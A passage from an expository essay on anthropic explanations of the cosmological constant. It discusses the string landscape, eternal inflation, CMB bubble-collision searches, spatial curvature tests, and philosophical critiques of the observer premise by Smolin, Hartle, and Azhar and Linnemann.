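The result depends on what one counts. In some families, the number of separate vacua grows exponentially, faster than any power. Baykara and colleagues weight each vacuum by the volume of the range over which its light fields can move. With many such fields this volume is tiny, like that of a sphere of fixed diameter in a high-dimensional space, so theories with many light fields contribute little to the total.

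They then speculate that vacua with positive Λ follow a similar pattern, with a density proportional to Λ⁻ᵇ⁻¹. The landscape might then be "dense enough near the flat limit to support anthropic selection" without being so dense as to overwhelm it. That would help with the spacing the argument requires. But they are extrapolating from vacua that physicists understand fairly well to vacua whose existence is still disputed. The density also rises without limit as Λ approaches zero, so by itself it gives no reason to expect the observed value instead of a much smaller one. Baykara and colleagues say they have nothing to add on the measure problem, the lack of an agreed way to turn such counts into probabilities.

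### How eternal inflation could fill the landscape

Even a dense landscape is only a list of possibilities, and Bousso and Polchinski describe a process that realises them. It starts in a region with large fluxes, whose positive λ makes it expand exponentially. Quantum tunnelling occasionally creates a bubble in this region, with a membrane as its wall. Inside the bubble, one of the fluxes is one unit smaller, which lowers λ by (n − ½)q². In the example with three fluxes, a region with n₁ = 3, n₂ = 1 and n₃ = 2 has λ = 0.76. If a bubble forms in which n₁ is 2, λ there drops by 0.75 to 0.01.

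The bubble's wall moves outwards at nearly the speed of light, but the surrounding space expands so fast that bubbles typically never meet. Some of the original region therefore always remains and keeps producing bubbles. New bubbles also form inside old ones as long as λ is positive there. With enough initial flux, every combination that leads to a small positive λ eventually occurs somewhere. This is one form of eternal inflation. In another, random quantum fluctuations keep pushing the inflaton, the field that drives inflation, back up as fast as it rolls down, so inflation ends in some places but continues in others.

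An earlier version of the mechanism, by David Brown and Claudio Teitelboim, used a single flux with tiny steps and would have produced an empty universe. Tunnelling is so slow that the expansion would dilute all matter long before λ became small. Bousso and Polchinski's larger steps may avoid this, because λ is still large just before the last jump and the resulting quantum fluctuations can displace the inflaton from its minimum. After the jump the inflaton rolls back, causing an ordinary period of inflation and then filling the bubble with hot matter. They estimate that this works if the theory's fundamental energy scale is at least about 10¹⁷ GeV. For lower scales they suggest that the inflaton could start out trapped behind its own barrier.

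Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains that defenders find the combination attractive because string theory appears to allow an immense number of values, and endless expansion leaves time for even the most improbable to occur. Ordinary inflation might be too short to reach enough vacua. *Bounding field excursions along null geodesics with applications to cosmology* (2025) considers a universe whose fields roll across the landscape without tunnelling. With fewer than about 75 such fields, reaching enough vacua takes more than the 30 to 60 "e-folds" of inflation (expansions by a factor of about 2.7) that cosmologists usually assume.

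Eternal inflation itself assumes that the first region has a positive λ and enough flux, and that tunnelling connects the vacua. Janssen believes that the evidence points to a multiverse, but accepts that a multiverse is not a rigorous consequence of string theory, because physicists have only begun to understand what the theory is.

### A multiverse without eternal inflation

The physicist Tom Banks has long been sceptical of this picture. In *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies*, Sidan A, Banks and Fischler (2026) maintain that the well-established string models all have a zero or negative Λ. They propose a different multiverse, one very large universe containing many black holes. Each black hole contains a region that looks to its inhabitants like a universe with a positive Λ. Λ differs from one black hole to another and can take arbitrarily many values.

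The model describes each of these universes as a block in a large matrix of quantum fields, and the size of the block determines Λ. The blocks start out separate and eventually mix with the rest of the matrix. This mixing corresponds to the inner universe collapsing and merging with its black hole. A universe whose Λ is near the Planck scale lasts only about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, while one with a small Λ can last a very long time. At any finite time the model is an ordinary quantum system with finitely many states. Its authors regard this as an advantage over eternal inflation, which they consider conjectural.

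This model therefore has regions with as many different values of Λ as one likes. But the variety comes from its initial conditions, which already contain blocks of many different sizes, whereas Bousso and Polchinski try to generate it from a single starting region. Sidan A and colleagues say that nobody inside one of these universes could tell whether the others exist. They also say that any multiverse explanation stretches "the boundaries of real science", and they would prefer to explain as few parameters this way as possible.

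This model could replace string theory and eternal inflation as SpecPhys, much as any of Weinberg's four proposals would have served in 1987. A large Λ would prevent galaxies from forming whether a universe began as a bubble or lies inside a black hole.

### Mathematical evidence and empirical support

Most of the results above are about what a theory implies. A proof that string theory has a long-lived vacuum with a small positive Λ would not show that nature obeys the theory's equations. Newton's equations imply that a lone planet orbits its star in an ellipse, and the proof of this remains correct even though Newton's theory is not exactly true.

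Some of the physics has empirical support. Physicists observe quantum tunnelling in radioactive decay, and McAllister and Schachner point out that inflationary theory predicted the temperature variations in the cosmic background radiation more than a decade before anyone measured them. This is evidence for a period of inflation in our own past, but much weaker evidence that inflation continues for ever elsewhere. No experiment has confirmed string theory. Smolin, in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, accepts reasoning from selection effects when we know the relevant conditions independently, but sees a "vast logical difference" between that and arguing from an unproven ensemble of universes.

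Mathematical results can still change how probable SpecPhys is. Suppose the physicist from the earlier example got her probability of 0.4 by giving string theory a probability of 0.5, and a probability of 0.8 that it has suitable vacua if it is true. A proof that the vacua exist would replace the 0.8 with 1 and raise her total to 0.5. The total might rise somewhat further, because the proof would also remove the worry that string theory conflicts with the observed acceleration. But she would still need observations to become confident that string theory is true. A proof that the vacua do *not* exist would reduce her probability for this version of SpecPhys to zero.

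## Does the argument need other universes to exist?

Multiverse is the hardest of the three premises to check. Koberinski and colleagues point out that we can observe other planets, stars and galaxies, but not other universes. They doubt that SpecPhys automatically supplies a multiverse, and question what other universes would contribute to the argument.

### A random process that runs once

Suppose physicists confirmed a theory in which a random process in the early universe set the value of Λ. The theory would assign a probability to each possible value. Koberinski and colleagues ask why this should imply that other universes exist, since a random process may run only once. Someone who rolls a die only once gets only one of its six possible results.

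Their example is electroweak symmetry breaking. At very high temperatures, electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force are aspects of a single electroweak force. As the early universe cooled, it had to settle into one of a continuous infinity of lower-energy states. Physicists can describe this as a single random event, without supposing that the other states occurred elsewhere. Koberinski and colleagues see no reason to treat a process that sets Λ differently. (In the standard theory, all the electroweak states give particles the same masses, so the example illustrates chance rather than varying parameters.)

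They allow one exception. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Janssen treats this as a separate and more abstract idea. Everett's interpretation makes the same predictions as its rivals, so no experiment can distinguish between them. The cosmological multiverse, by contrast, is a hypothesis about what one vast spacetime contains.

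The one-run objection shows that a theory can be probabilistic without implying many universes. It is weaker against eternal inflation, which also implies that the random process repeats. According to the review *Cosmology using numerical relativity* (2024), the parent region never runs out if bubbles form more slowly than it expands, so the process can repeat without end.

Physicists have also proposed repeating processes other than eternal inflation. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter by Bostrom, describes an idea associated with John Wheeler, in which the universe repeatedly collapses and re-expands, with new constants each time. Deriving Multiverse from SpecPhys therefore requires a claim about repetition.

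### The range without an ensemble

The argument from well-supported physics gave a range for our parameters without any premise about other universes. The strong argument doesn't need one either, since the bridge to habitability and the existence of observers in our universe are enough to show that its parameters lie in Δ. In the dial example, it makes no difference whether there are a million universes with dials or only ours. Adding Multiverse to the premises leaves the argument valid, but the conclusion follows without it. The version without Multiverse also assumes less, because its bridge has to hold only for our universe.

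A process that never sets a dial above 45 narrows the range whether it runs once or many times, so the restriction comes from the process rather than the ensemble.

### Probabilities over possible universes

A defender might instead want the multiverse to supply the probabilities. In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) maintain that anthropic reasoning about the cosmological constant, Λ, needs a physical mechanism that lets Λ vary. But they remark that the probabilities are calculated the same way whether the universes in the ensemble actually exist or are merely possible.

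Suppose all thousand settings of the dial are equally probable. If the process runs once and produces a universe with observers, the probability that its dial reads 50 is 1/21, since 21 settings allow observers. If the process runs a million times, about 1,000 universes get each setting. About 21,000 universes have observers, and the dial reads 50 in about 1,000 of them, which is again 1/21.

The two calculations can give different results when some universes have more observers than others. Suppose that a universe has one million observers if its dial reads from 40 to 49, and ten million if it reads from 50 to 60. If a large ensemble of these universes exists, about 92 per cent of observers live where the dial reads 50 or more. If the process runs once, and we learn only that it produced observers, the probability of such a reading is 11/21, or about 52 per cent, because a universe with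 one million observers is as certain to contain observers as one with ten million.

Getting 92 per cent from a single run requires the added rule that our existence makes a more populous universe proportionally more probable. Sorini and colleagues assume that the probability of generating observers is proportional to the share of ordinary matter that turns into stars. If life is so rare that most universes have none, this assumption makes the two calculations agree, because doubling the number of stars roughly doubles the chance that any observers arise. Their remark therefore seems right if life is rare, but it does not hold in general.

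### What an actual ensemble adds

A large ensemble makes it likely that a habitable universe exists at all. In the dial example, a single run has only a 2.1 per cent chance of producing one. With N independent runs, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.979ᴺ,

which is about 88 per cent for 100 runs and almost exactly 1 for 1,000. Sorini and colleagues see this as the advantage of a real multiverse: a sufficiently large one is guaranteed to contain universes suitable for forming structure, however untypical they are.

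Bostrom argues that the other universes must be real for this purpose, and that an ensemble of possible universes "would not do". They must also differ from one another. A million universes whose dials are all set to 700 would contain no more observers than one such universe. If the ensemble is large and varied, a selection effect explains why we see one of the rare habitable universes.

He illustrates this by changing an example of the philosopher Ian Hacking's. A gambler has to wait outside a room until someone inside rolls a double six. If the people inside roll the dice 100 times, the gambler has about a 94 per cent chance of getting in. If they roll only once, the chance is 1 in 36, and it doesn't help that they could have rolled 99 more times. The rule about entry explains why the gambler never sees any other result. But it takes repeated rolls to make it likely that the gambler sees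 a result at all. (Whether our own existence is evidence for many universes is a further question.)

Koberinski and colleagues recognise this use of the multiverse and consider it closer to weak anthropic reasoning. They object that it works only if we already have good grounds for believing in the other universes. This seems fair, because although we can infer the range without a multiverse, we cannot say that a habitable universe was bound to exist among many universes unless there really are many.

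### The search for bubble collisions

Eternal inflation may let us find evidence of other regions. Most pairs of bubbles never meet, but *A status report on the observability of cosmic bubble collisions* (Aguirre and Johnson, 2009) explains that each bubble must still collide with some others. A collision with our bubble would disturb part of the space inside it and might have left a mark on the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the radiation left over from the hot early universe.

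The collision should make the CMB slightly warmer or cooler within a disc on the sky. The CMB reaches us from a distant sphere centred on us, and the edge of the disturbed region is nearly flat on that scale, so the two intersect in a circle. Osborne, Senatore and Smith write in *Collisions with other Universes* (2013) that the details of the collision affect the signal's strength but not its shape. They expect a typical disc to have an angular radius of about one radian, or 57 degrees.

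The earliest search used seven years of data from WMAP, a NASA satellite that mapped the CMB. *First Observational Tests of Eternal Inflation* (2010) reports no need to add collisions to the standard cosmological model. It puts the average number of detectable collisions over the whole sky below 1.6, at 68 per cent confidence.

Feeney, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Detection Algorithm for Early-Universe Relics in the Cosmic Microwave Background*, extended the search of the same data to much larger discs and obtained a limit of 4.0 at the stricter level of 95 per cent. Their program found 32 candidates. They removed those that the Milky Way mostly obscured, merged duplicates, and required the rest to show up at a second frequency, which left 11. For each one, they compared a model with a collision against a model without. The collision model can place a disc of almost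 any size anywhere, so the comparison penalises it for that flexibility. Even for the best candidate, the comparison favoured the model without a collision by a factor of about 290.

They had also run the program on a simulated sky with no collisions. It found 12 candidates there, and the best was slightly stronger than the best on the real sky. This suggests that ordinary variations in the CMB, together with noise, are enough to explain the real candidates.

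Osborne and colleagues analysed the whole WMAP sky at once instead of first picking out candidates, and they found no signal either. Of 5,000 simulated skies without a collision, 48.6 per cent looked more like a sky with a collision than the real sky did. They also looked for the combined effect of many collisions too faint to detect individually, and found no evidence of it.

### Why the signal could be too faint

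These limits apply only to collisions strong enough to detect. Feeney, Elsner and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting constraints from the cosmic microwave background on eternal inflation*, give a formula for the disturbance in the simplest models. For given properties of the bubbles, its size is roughly

a√Ω_k + bΩ_k,

where a and b depend on the bubbles and on how far apart they formed. Ω_k measures how much the curvature of space contributes to the expansion of the universe today. By convention, Ω_k is positive when the curvature is negative.

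Inflation flattens space, which weakens the signal. *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?* (Guth and Nomura, 2012) uses the approximation that Ω_k is proportional to e⁻²ᴺ, where N is the number of e-folds of ordinary inflation inside our bubble. Ten extra e-folds would reduce Ω_k by a factor of about 500 million, and the √Ω_k part of the signal by a factor of about 22,000. Failure to find a disc is therefore weak evidence against eternal inflation, because collisions may have left traces too faint to detect.

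Better maps of the CMB's temperature will not help much, because its natural variations can hide a faint disc and we have only one sky to examine. Feeney and colleagues forecast in 2015 that further temperature data would bring no improvement. Adding polarisation, the direction in which the light waves vibrate, would make collisions about 30 per cent easier to detect, but even perfect polarisation data would be only marginally better than those from Planck, the European satellite that followed WMAP.

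Cai, Zhang and Guan (2025), in *Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields*, propose a way around this limit. Electrons in distant parts of the universe scatter CMB light towards us, and the scattered light carries information about how the CMB looks from there. Astronomers could partly reconstruct these distant views by combining CMB maps with galaxy surveys. Cai and colleagues report that existing limits on the strength of a collision are around 10⁻⁴, and forecast that future instruments could tighten these limits about tenfold. They assume that the direction of the collision is already known, which makes the task easier. They describe bubble collisions as "observationally unconfirmed".

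### What a collision would show

Osborne and colleagues think a detection would have "tremendous implications". It would show that eternal inflation preceded ordinary inflation and that the laws of physics allow at least two vacua. They add that it would hint at a landscape of vacua, and so provide indirect evidence for string theory and for Weinberg's explanation of Λ.

Koberinski and colleagues are much less convinced. They write that even a trace with the right appearance would be "quite weak evidence" unless physicists could rule out other plausible causes. One possible cause is a cosmic texture, a knot in a field left over from a change of state in the early universe. A collapsing texture would also make a round spot in the CMB. Feeney and colleagues searched for textures as well in 2012, and the Cold Spot, an unusually cold patch of sky, was a candidate for both.

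Feeney and colleagues note that a bubble collision, unlike a texture, should leave a characteristic pattern in the CMB's polarisation, which may make it possible to tell the two apart. A disc with both the predicted temperature and the predicted polarisation would be considerably stronger evidence for another bubble than a warm or cold spot alone.

It would still fall well short of what the argument about Λ assumes. The other bubble might have the same vacuum as ours, and the 2015 forecast by Feeney and colleagues covered only collisions between identical bubbles. The parent region would have a different vacuum energy, but that would give us only two values. The strong anthropic argument needs enough values for some to fall within the tiny permitted range.

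### What the curvature of space could show

Curvature provides another test. In *Observational Consequences of a Landscape*, Freivogel, Kleban and colleagues argue that if our universe is a bubble that formed by tunnelling from another vacuum, space should be negatively curved, or "open", so that initially parallel lines slowly spread apart. The curvature would be measurable only if inflation inside the bubble lasted little longer than it had to. They don't consider this the most likely outcome, but they think the chance is not negligible.

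Guth and Nomura work out what a measurement of spatial curvature, Ω_k, would imply. Small density variations can mimic curvature of about 10⁻⁵, so Guth and Nomura take 10⁻⁴ as the level at which a result would be informative. If Ω_k were below about −10⁻⁴, space would be positively curved, or "closed", which they say would exclude the eternally inflating multiverse as currently understood. If Ω_k were above about 10⁻⁴, they would conclude that our universe began as a bubble.

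An open universe would also count against the version of eternal inflation in which quantum fluctuations keep pushing the inflaton back up. *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012) reaches both conclusions. These fluctuations create large density differences over very large distances. If inflation had ended early enough to leave measurable curvature, we should be able to see those differences too.

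Some physicists dispute that a closed universe would refute the landscape. In *Does string theory predict an open universe?*, Buniy and colleagues find that the prediction of an open universe depends on unknown properties of the landscape, because tunnelling can happen in more than one way. Under assumptions they consider plausible, universes like ours are as likely to be closed as open. *Lorentzian Vacuum Transitions* (2020) raises the possibility that tunnelling produces a closed universe, which would reverse the usual prediction. If either paper is right, the sign of the curvature is a much less decisive test of the landscape.

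Measurements have given mixed evidence on whether space is flat or closed. Physicists state the strength of such results in σ. If space were flat, chance would produce a departure of at least 2σ about one time in 20, and of at least 3σ about one time in 370. The overview *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports that an earlier release of Planck data, analysed on its own, favoured a closed universe at more than 3σ, but that most other data are compatible with flat space. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) finds only a 1.5σ preference for a closed universe from the CMB, and adding galaxy distances from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) brings the result closer to flat.

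Several recent combinations of data instead favour an open universe. *It's All Ok* (2025) quotes Ω_k = 0.0023 ± 0.0011 from DESI and the CMB, and *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy* (2026) gets about 0.003, with a preference of up to 2.7σ. Either value would be more than 20 times Guth and Nomura's threshold.

The result depends on how physicists analyse the data. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds that DESI data alone are fully consistent with flat space. Adding CMB data gives a 2.4σ preference for an open universe, but this drops below 2σ with a different statistical treatment of the Planck data. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (September 2026) used distances in the later universe without assuming a particular expansion history. It also found hints of an open universe, in some cases at about 3σ, but described them as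 inconclusive. Since the earlier 3σ preference for a closed universe has not held up in other data, it seems too soon to rely on these hints.

Even a firm measurement of negative curvature would not prove that there is a multiverse. Guth and Nomura infer that our universe is a bubble by comparing four possible histories of the universe before ordinary inflation, three of which involve eternal inflation. A sceptic could propose instead that there is only one universe, which began with negative curvature and did not inflate for long enough to make the curvature undetectable.

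## What does the premise that observers exist contribute?

Hardly anyone would deny Anthropic, the premise that observers like us exist, but an argument can include a true premise that isn't needed to reach its conclusion. Smolin thinks the best-known anthropic arguments do this, and Azhar and Linnemann want to replace Anthropic with a premise that doesn't mention observers.

### "Observers exist" and "observers must exist"

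Some versions of the argument start from the claim that observers *must* exist. This is a modal claim, one about what is possible or necessary, and it supports a different conclusion than the premise that observers do exist.

Suppose Anna is a grandmother. Every grandmother must have had a child, so Anna had a child. It doesn't follow that she was bound to have one, because she might never have become a grandmother. Similarly, any universe with observers must have parameters in the permitted range, Δ, and ours has observers, so its parameters lie in Δ. They might still have fallen outside Δ, in which case we would not be here. To conclude that they *had* to lie in Δ, we would need to know that observers had to exist, which doesn't follow from our existence.

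The modal claim also conflicts with the other premises. If every universe must contain observers, every dial in the earlier example must read between 40 and 60. This contradicts the assumption that every setting from 1 to 1000 occurs somewhere. A selection effect requires some universes that nobody observes, and the modal claim rules them out.

The weaker claim that observers must exist *somewhere* in the ensemble would not help, because the universe with parameters in Δ need not be ours.

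Roush argues that "must" can explain the values of the parameters only if it describes a necessity in the world, not just an inference from our existence. In Roush's example, a Nazi spins a roulette wheel and will spare a prisoner only if one particular colour and number come up. The prisoner survives and later has a child, who may feel that their existence was "meant to be", but this feeling doesn't explain why the wheel stopped where it did. Roush finds the claim that observers had to be possible almost as uninformative, because it implies that the parameters didn't arise by chance but doesn't identify what produced them.

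One could add that God wanted observers, or that many universes exist for the sake of producing them. Roush thinks neither idea is useful in physics, though a multiverse that arises by a physical process may be. Hoyle had a similar reaction to the modal claim. *The Anthropic Principle and the Duration of the Cosmological Past* quotes him recalling that in 1953 it did not occur to him that "it is our existence that forces the nuclear details". He calls this idea "essentially the common religious position taken backwards".

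The claim that observers exist supports, by itself, the more modest conclusion that our universe is one of those that permit observers. According to *Against Self-Location* (2024), we can be certain of this because it depends only on which physical circumstances are compatible with our experiences. There may be no correct way to divide our confidence among the universes that permit observers.

### Smolin's reconstruction

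Koberinski and colleagues' remark about rocks and neutron stars was about the argument from well-supported physics, but it applies to the strong argument too. If observers need a rocky planet and much else, the range that allows rocks will be wider than the range that allows observers, so requiring observers could still be useful as a stricter condition.

Smolin denies that they play even this role in the famous examples. In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, he breaks Hoyle's prediction into four steps, which run roughly as follows:

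1. X is necessary for life.
2. X is true of our universe.
3. Given the known laws of physics, and perhaps other observations, if X is true then so is Y.
4. Therefore Y is true.

For Hoyle, X is that carbon is plentiful, and Y is that the carbon nucleus has the resonance. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 alone, so we could delete step 1 without weakening the prediction.

The history fits this reconstruction. Kragh's *When is a prediction anthropic?* (2010) finds that people did not commonly treat the prediction as anthropic until the 1980s, after the anthropic principle had appeared.

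Smolin analyses Weinberg's upper limit on Λ in the same way. Here X is the existence of galaxies, which we can see, and Y is the claim that Λ is not large enough to have prevented them from forming. When the string theorist Leonard Susskind asked him for a summary of his case, Smolin wrote that Weinberg and others had added the anthropic principle to "an already correct argument" (Smolin and Susskind 2004, *Smolin Vs. Susskind*).

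If the aim is to learn about our own universe, Smolin seems to be right whenever we can observe X directly. We could learn something new from our existence only if we depended on a condition that nobody had checked. If biologists discovered that human cells need a trace of some element that chemists had never detected on Earth, we could infer that the element is present here. Even then, the evidence would come from our cells, and it would be just as good if they belonged to a creature that observed nothing.

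### Hartle's three cases

Hartle provides a way to measure how much the premise contributes. He writes the probability of some feature of the universe, α, as

p(α | β, 'us', H, Ψ).

The vertical bar means "given". H represents the laws that govern how the universe changes, Ψ is its quantum state, β is any other information we have, and 'us' is a description of ourselves. Hartle treats 'us' like any other information. For instance, we probably can't predict when the sun will rise tomorrow from H and Ψ alone, but we can if β includes a few earlier positions of the Earth.

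We can find out what 'us' contributes by calculating the probabilities with and without it. Hartle describes three possible results for a parameter such as Λ. We can illustrate them with the dial if we assume that every habitable setting is certain to produce observers.

The premise that observers exist is unnecessary if the theory already determines the parameter. If the theory gives a 99.9 per cent chance that the dial reads 50, learning that observers exist makes almost no difference.

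Anthropic reasoning is *inconclusive* if the probabilities are spread out whether or not we assume that observers exist. Suppose that all thousand settings of a parameter are equally probable and that observers can arise only in settings 101 to 900. Assuming that observers exist raises the probability of each habitable setting from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent, which is hardly informative. In such a case, Hartle advises measuring the parameter and using the result to predict other things.

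The premise that observers exist, 'us', is *helpful* if the probabilities are spread out without it but concentrated with it. If observers arise only at settings 40 to 60, the probability of each of those settings rises from 0.1 to about 4.8 per cent, and the probability of each of the other 979 drops to zero. Hartle says that anthropic reasoning then helps to explain the parameter's value.

Which case applies to Λ depends on the theory, and Hartle shows that without a theory, the premise that observers exist helps us predict very little. Suppose we assumed only that the quantum state of the universe is compatible with what we have directly observed. Even if we had recorded every millimetre of the first kilometre above the Earth's surface, we would have covered only about 10⁻⁶⁰ of the volume within our cosmic horizon. Almost any state would remain possible, and the best prediction for the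 rest of the universe would be close to a featureless equilibrium at infinite temperature, which is not what astronomers see.

Hartle's notation also makes Smolin's objection more precise. Smolin in effect puts galaxies into β, and then adding 'us' changes very little:

p(Λ | galaxies, 'us', H, Ψ) ≈ p(Λ | galaxies, H, Ψ).

The two sides could differ if Λ affected the chance of observers in some further way, for example by changing how many galaxies form. If β does not include galaxies, 'us' may be very informative. So whether the premise adds information depends on what else one has already assumed.

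### What observers see across an ensemble

A defender of the strong argument can reply that Smolin's four steps concern only our universe. The ensemble explanation includes a more general claim, that *every universe anyone observes* has parameters in Δ. Seeing carbon and galaxies around us does not establish this claim, because observers elsewhere might not see them. To establish it, we need the premise that observers require carbon or galaxies, which is the step Smolin deleted.

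Neutron stars cannot take the place of observers here. If observers don't need neutron stars, somebody may live in a universe that has none, whereas nobody lives in a universe without observers. Smolin accepts that life matters when a claim concerns the part of an ensemble that contains life. His remaining objection is that we have no independent knowledge of such an ensemble.

The difference is clearer when the argument uses probabilities. Carter proposed in his 2004 talk that we should spread the probability of our situation evenly over all observers comparable to us, including extraterrestrials of similar intellectual ability, instead of over all of space and time. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) uses this idea to calculate the average value of a quantity O that observers should expect to measure:

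⟨O⟩ ∝ ∫ p(x) O(x) N(x) dx.

Here x stands for the parameters, p(x) describes how common they are among universes, and N(x) is the number of observers in a universe with those parameters.

Counting something else would give a different answer. In the earlier example, about 92 per cent of observers lived where the dial read 50 or more, because those universes had ten times as many observers each. Now suppose that universes with readings from 40 to 49 have ten billion neutron stars each, and those from 50 to 60 only one billion. Just 10 per cent of neutron stars are then in universes with a reading of 50 or more. The permitted range is 40 to 60 in both calculations, but the expected reading is different. (Whether we should reason as though we were random observers is a separate question.)

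Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, thinks that observers aren't needed even here. In an example from John Leslie, three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand do in another. If you have an emerald but don't know which century it is, the probability that you are in the larger group seems to be 5000/5003. Burock replaces the people with green balls. If you are holding a ball from either a group of three or a group of five thousand, the same reasoning gives a probability of 5000/5003 that it came from the larger group. He concludes that the main difficulty is how to assign probabilities when we don't know how something was selected, and that this difficulty isn't specific to observers.

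Burock is right about the arithmetic. It works equally well for wolves, which he uses to show when the size of a group matters. If a forest contains either a pack of five or a pack of ten, with equal probability, and someone is certain to show you a wolf, the two sizes remain equally likely after you see it. If both packs live there and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger pack as from the smaller.

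But the arithmetic does not determine what to count. You count balls because you are holding a ball. With universes, the evidence consists of observations, which only observers make. This is a reason to count observers instead of neutron stars, and it does not require observers to be special in any deeper sense.

### How physicists replace observers in practice

Nobody knows how to calculate the number of observers in a universe. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* breaks the number down into protons per universe, stars per proton and observers per star. Physicists can estimate the first two, but the last is "highly sensitive to assumptions made about habitability".

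*Axiverse Lampposts* (2026), which concerns the amount of dark matter, avoids the problem by assuming that a constant fraction of ordinary matter becomes observers. This fraction cancels when one compares universes, so one only needs to count the protons and neutrons in the region that can be in causal contact with an observer. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) gives up on counting observers and calls the prospect of a well-defined weighting by observers "hopeless". One difficulty is that observers have memories and communicate, so it is unclear which observations to count separately. This model treats observations made at the same cosmic time as one, and considers the period during which a universe could host observers, up to a trillion years.

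Each replacement introduces an assumption. Dàvila makes this point about Weinberg, who took the number of observers to be proportional to the amount of matter in galaxies. If something else strongly affects how often observers arise, weighting universes by the matter in their galaxies will be misleading.

### The effective observation principle

Azhar and Linnemann argue that physicists must use a replacement. Our best physical theories are effective theories, which work only within a limited range of energies or distances. The standard model of cosmology, for instance, has variables for the density of energy at each place and time, but none from which one could calculate an observer's date of birth or make of car. The theory can describe conditions in which observers might arise, but whether they do is an accident within the theory.

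They restate Carter's principle as a conditional: if we can expect to observe a value from a certain set, then that set must allow observers to arise. The observers in the first half are us, so we don't need a definition to identify them. In the second half, "observers" needs a meaning within the theory but has none.

To show the difficulty, they imagine that "our presence as observers" means the presence of Joe, a 24-year-old from Cambridge. Joe could not exist if his parents had never met, but that should not affect what a cosmologist expects to measure. Once we remove conditions like this, we are left with ones such as "variations in density were small in the early universe", which matter to cosmology but do not mention Joe or any other observer.

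Azhar and Linnemann therefore replace observers with an entity that the theory can describe, which they call δ. Their effective observation principle is that the conditions necessary for δ restrict what we can expect to observe. There is no set method for choosing δ, but they recommend making it as specific to our situation as the theory can express. A vague choice, such as slight unevenness in the early universe, would rule out very little. If it is unclear which conditions a specific δ requires, they prefer a less restrictive δ.

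Earman's comparison of Dirac's theory with the standard one has the same problem, because it used the probability of life given each theory. Neither theory contains a term for life, so it is unclear what an exact value for this probability would mean. The probability of δ may be hard to calculate, but it is well defined.

### Stable carbon as a replacement for observers

One of their applications reinterprets a calculation by Barrow and Tipler about carbon-12, the common form of carbon. It uses the liquid-drop model, which treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of fluid. The strong nuclear force acts like surface tension and holds the drop together, while electric repulsion between the protons pushes it apart. A nucleus with Z protons, and A protons and neutrons in total, will not split if

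Z²/A < 2aₛ/a_c ≈ 49,

where aₛ measures the surface tension and a_c the repulsion. Carbon-12 has six protons and six neutrons, so Z²/A is 36/12 = 3, comfortably below the limit.

Now let the strengths of the two forces vary. The surface tension is proportional to αₛ², where αₛ is the strength of the strong force, and the repulsion is proportional to the fine-structure constant, α. If a subscript 0 marks the measured values, carbon-12 remains stable only if

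α/α₀ ≲ 16(αₛ/αₛ₀)².

With the strong force at its measured strength, α could be up to about 16 times larger than it is. If αₛ were halved, α could be only about four times larger.

Barrow and Tipler presented this as an application of the weak anthropic principle. Azhar and Linnemann point out that the derivation never uses observers. Its δ is a stable carbon atom, which the liquid-drop model can represent by the numbers Z and A. They add that requiring other nuclei important for life to be stable as well would bring the limit closer to the measured value. Their formula gives the following limits on α if αₛ stays the same, with uranium added for comparison:

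| Nucleus | Z²/A | Largest α/α₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 | 3 | 16 |
| Nitrogen-14 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Oxygen-16 | 4 | 12 |
| Sulphur-32 | 8 | 6 |
| Uranium-238 | 36 | 1.4 |

Uranium gives by far the tightest limit, and we know our universe contains it. Someone who only wanted to restrict α in our universe would therefore choose uranium and ignore life. But observers can presumably live without uranium, so this limit doesn't restrict which universes they could exist in. Azhar and Linnemann accept that we choose δ by considering what beings at least somewhat like us need, and say their principle is relative to a class of observers "in a mild sense".

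### The revised third premise

Applied to the schema, their proposal replaces Anthropic with the premise that δ exists:

(SpecPhys ∧ Multiverse ∧ δ exists) → {Aᵢ} ∈ Δ_δ,

where Δ_δ is the range that permits δ. The new premise is still one that we can establish by ordinary observation. The bridge from parameter values to habitability becomes a bridge from parameter values to δ, which physicists can actually calculate. For conclusions about our own universe, this is an improvement, and it largely concedes Smolin's point.

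To infer that every observed universe in an ensemble has parameters in Δ_δ, we must also assume that observers arise only where δ exists. An effective theory cannot confirm this assumption because it has no term for observers. If some observers could exist without carbon, the limit on α would still hold in our universe, but other observers might live in universes where it fails.

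## How is the permitted range of a parameter calculated?

To calculate a permitted range, physicists choose a proxy for observers, decide which other quantities to hold fixed, and work out how the proxy depends on the parameter. The standard example is Weinberg's 1987 upper limit on the cosmological constant, Λ, which uses galaxies as the proxy.

The calculation is easier with densities. A given Λ has the same effect as a constant density of empty space, ρ_V = Λc²/8πG, which physicists call the vacuum density. We can measure it in units of ρ₀, the average density of matter in our universe today. Vilenkin's *Anthropic predictions* puts the observed vacuum density at about 2.3ρ₀.

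### How a positive Λ stops galaxies from forming

A positive Λ acts like a repulsion that grows with distance. Nobbenhuis (2006), in *The Cosmological Constant Problem, an Inspiration for New Physics*, derives this from Einstein's equations for weak gravity. At a distance r from a mass M, the inward pull is

GM/r² − Λc²r/3.

The gravitational attraction of a mass M and the repulsion due to Λ cancel at the distance r where r³ = 3GM/Λc². For the observed Λ and a trillion solar masses, roughly the mass of a large galaxy, that distance is about 3.6 million light years, far beyond the galaxy's stars. *Where the world stands still* (2013) obtains the same distance for the largest radius that a region of mass M can reach and still fall back.

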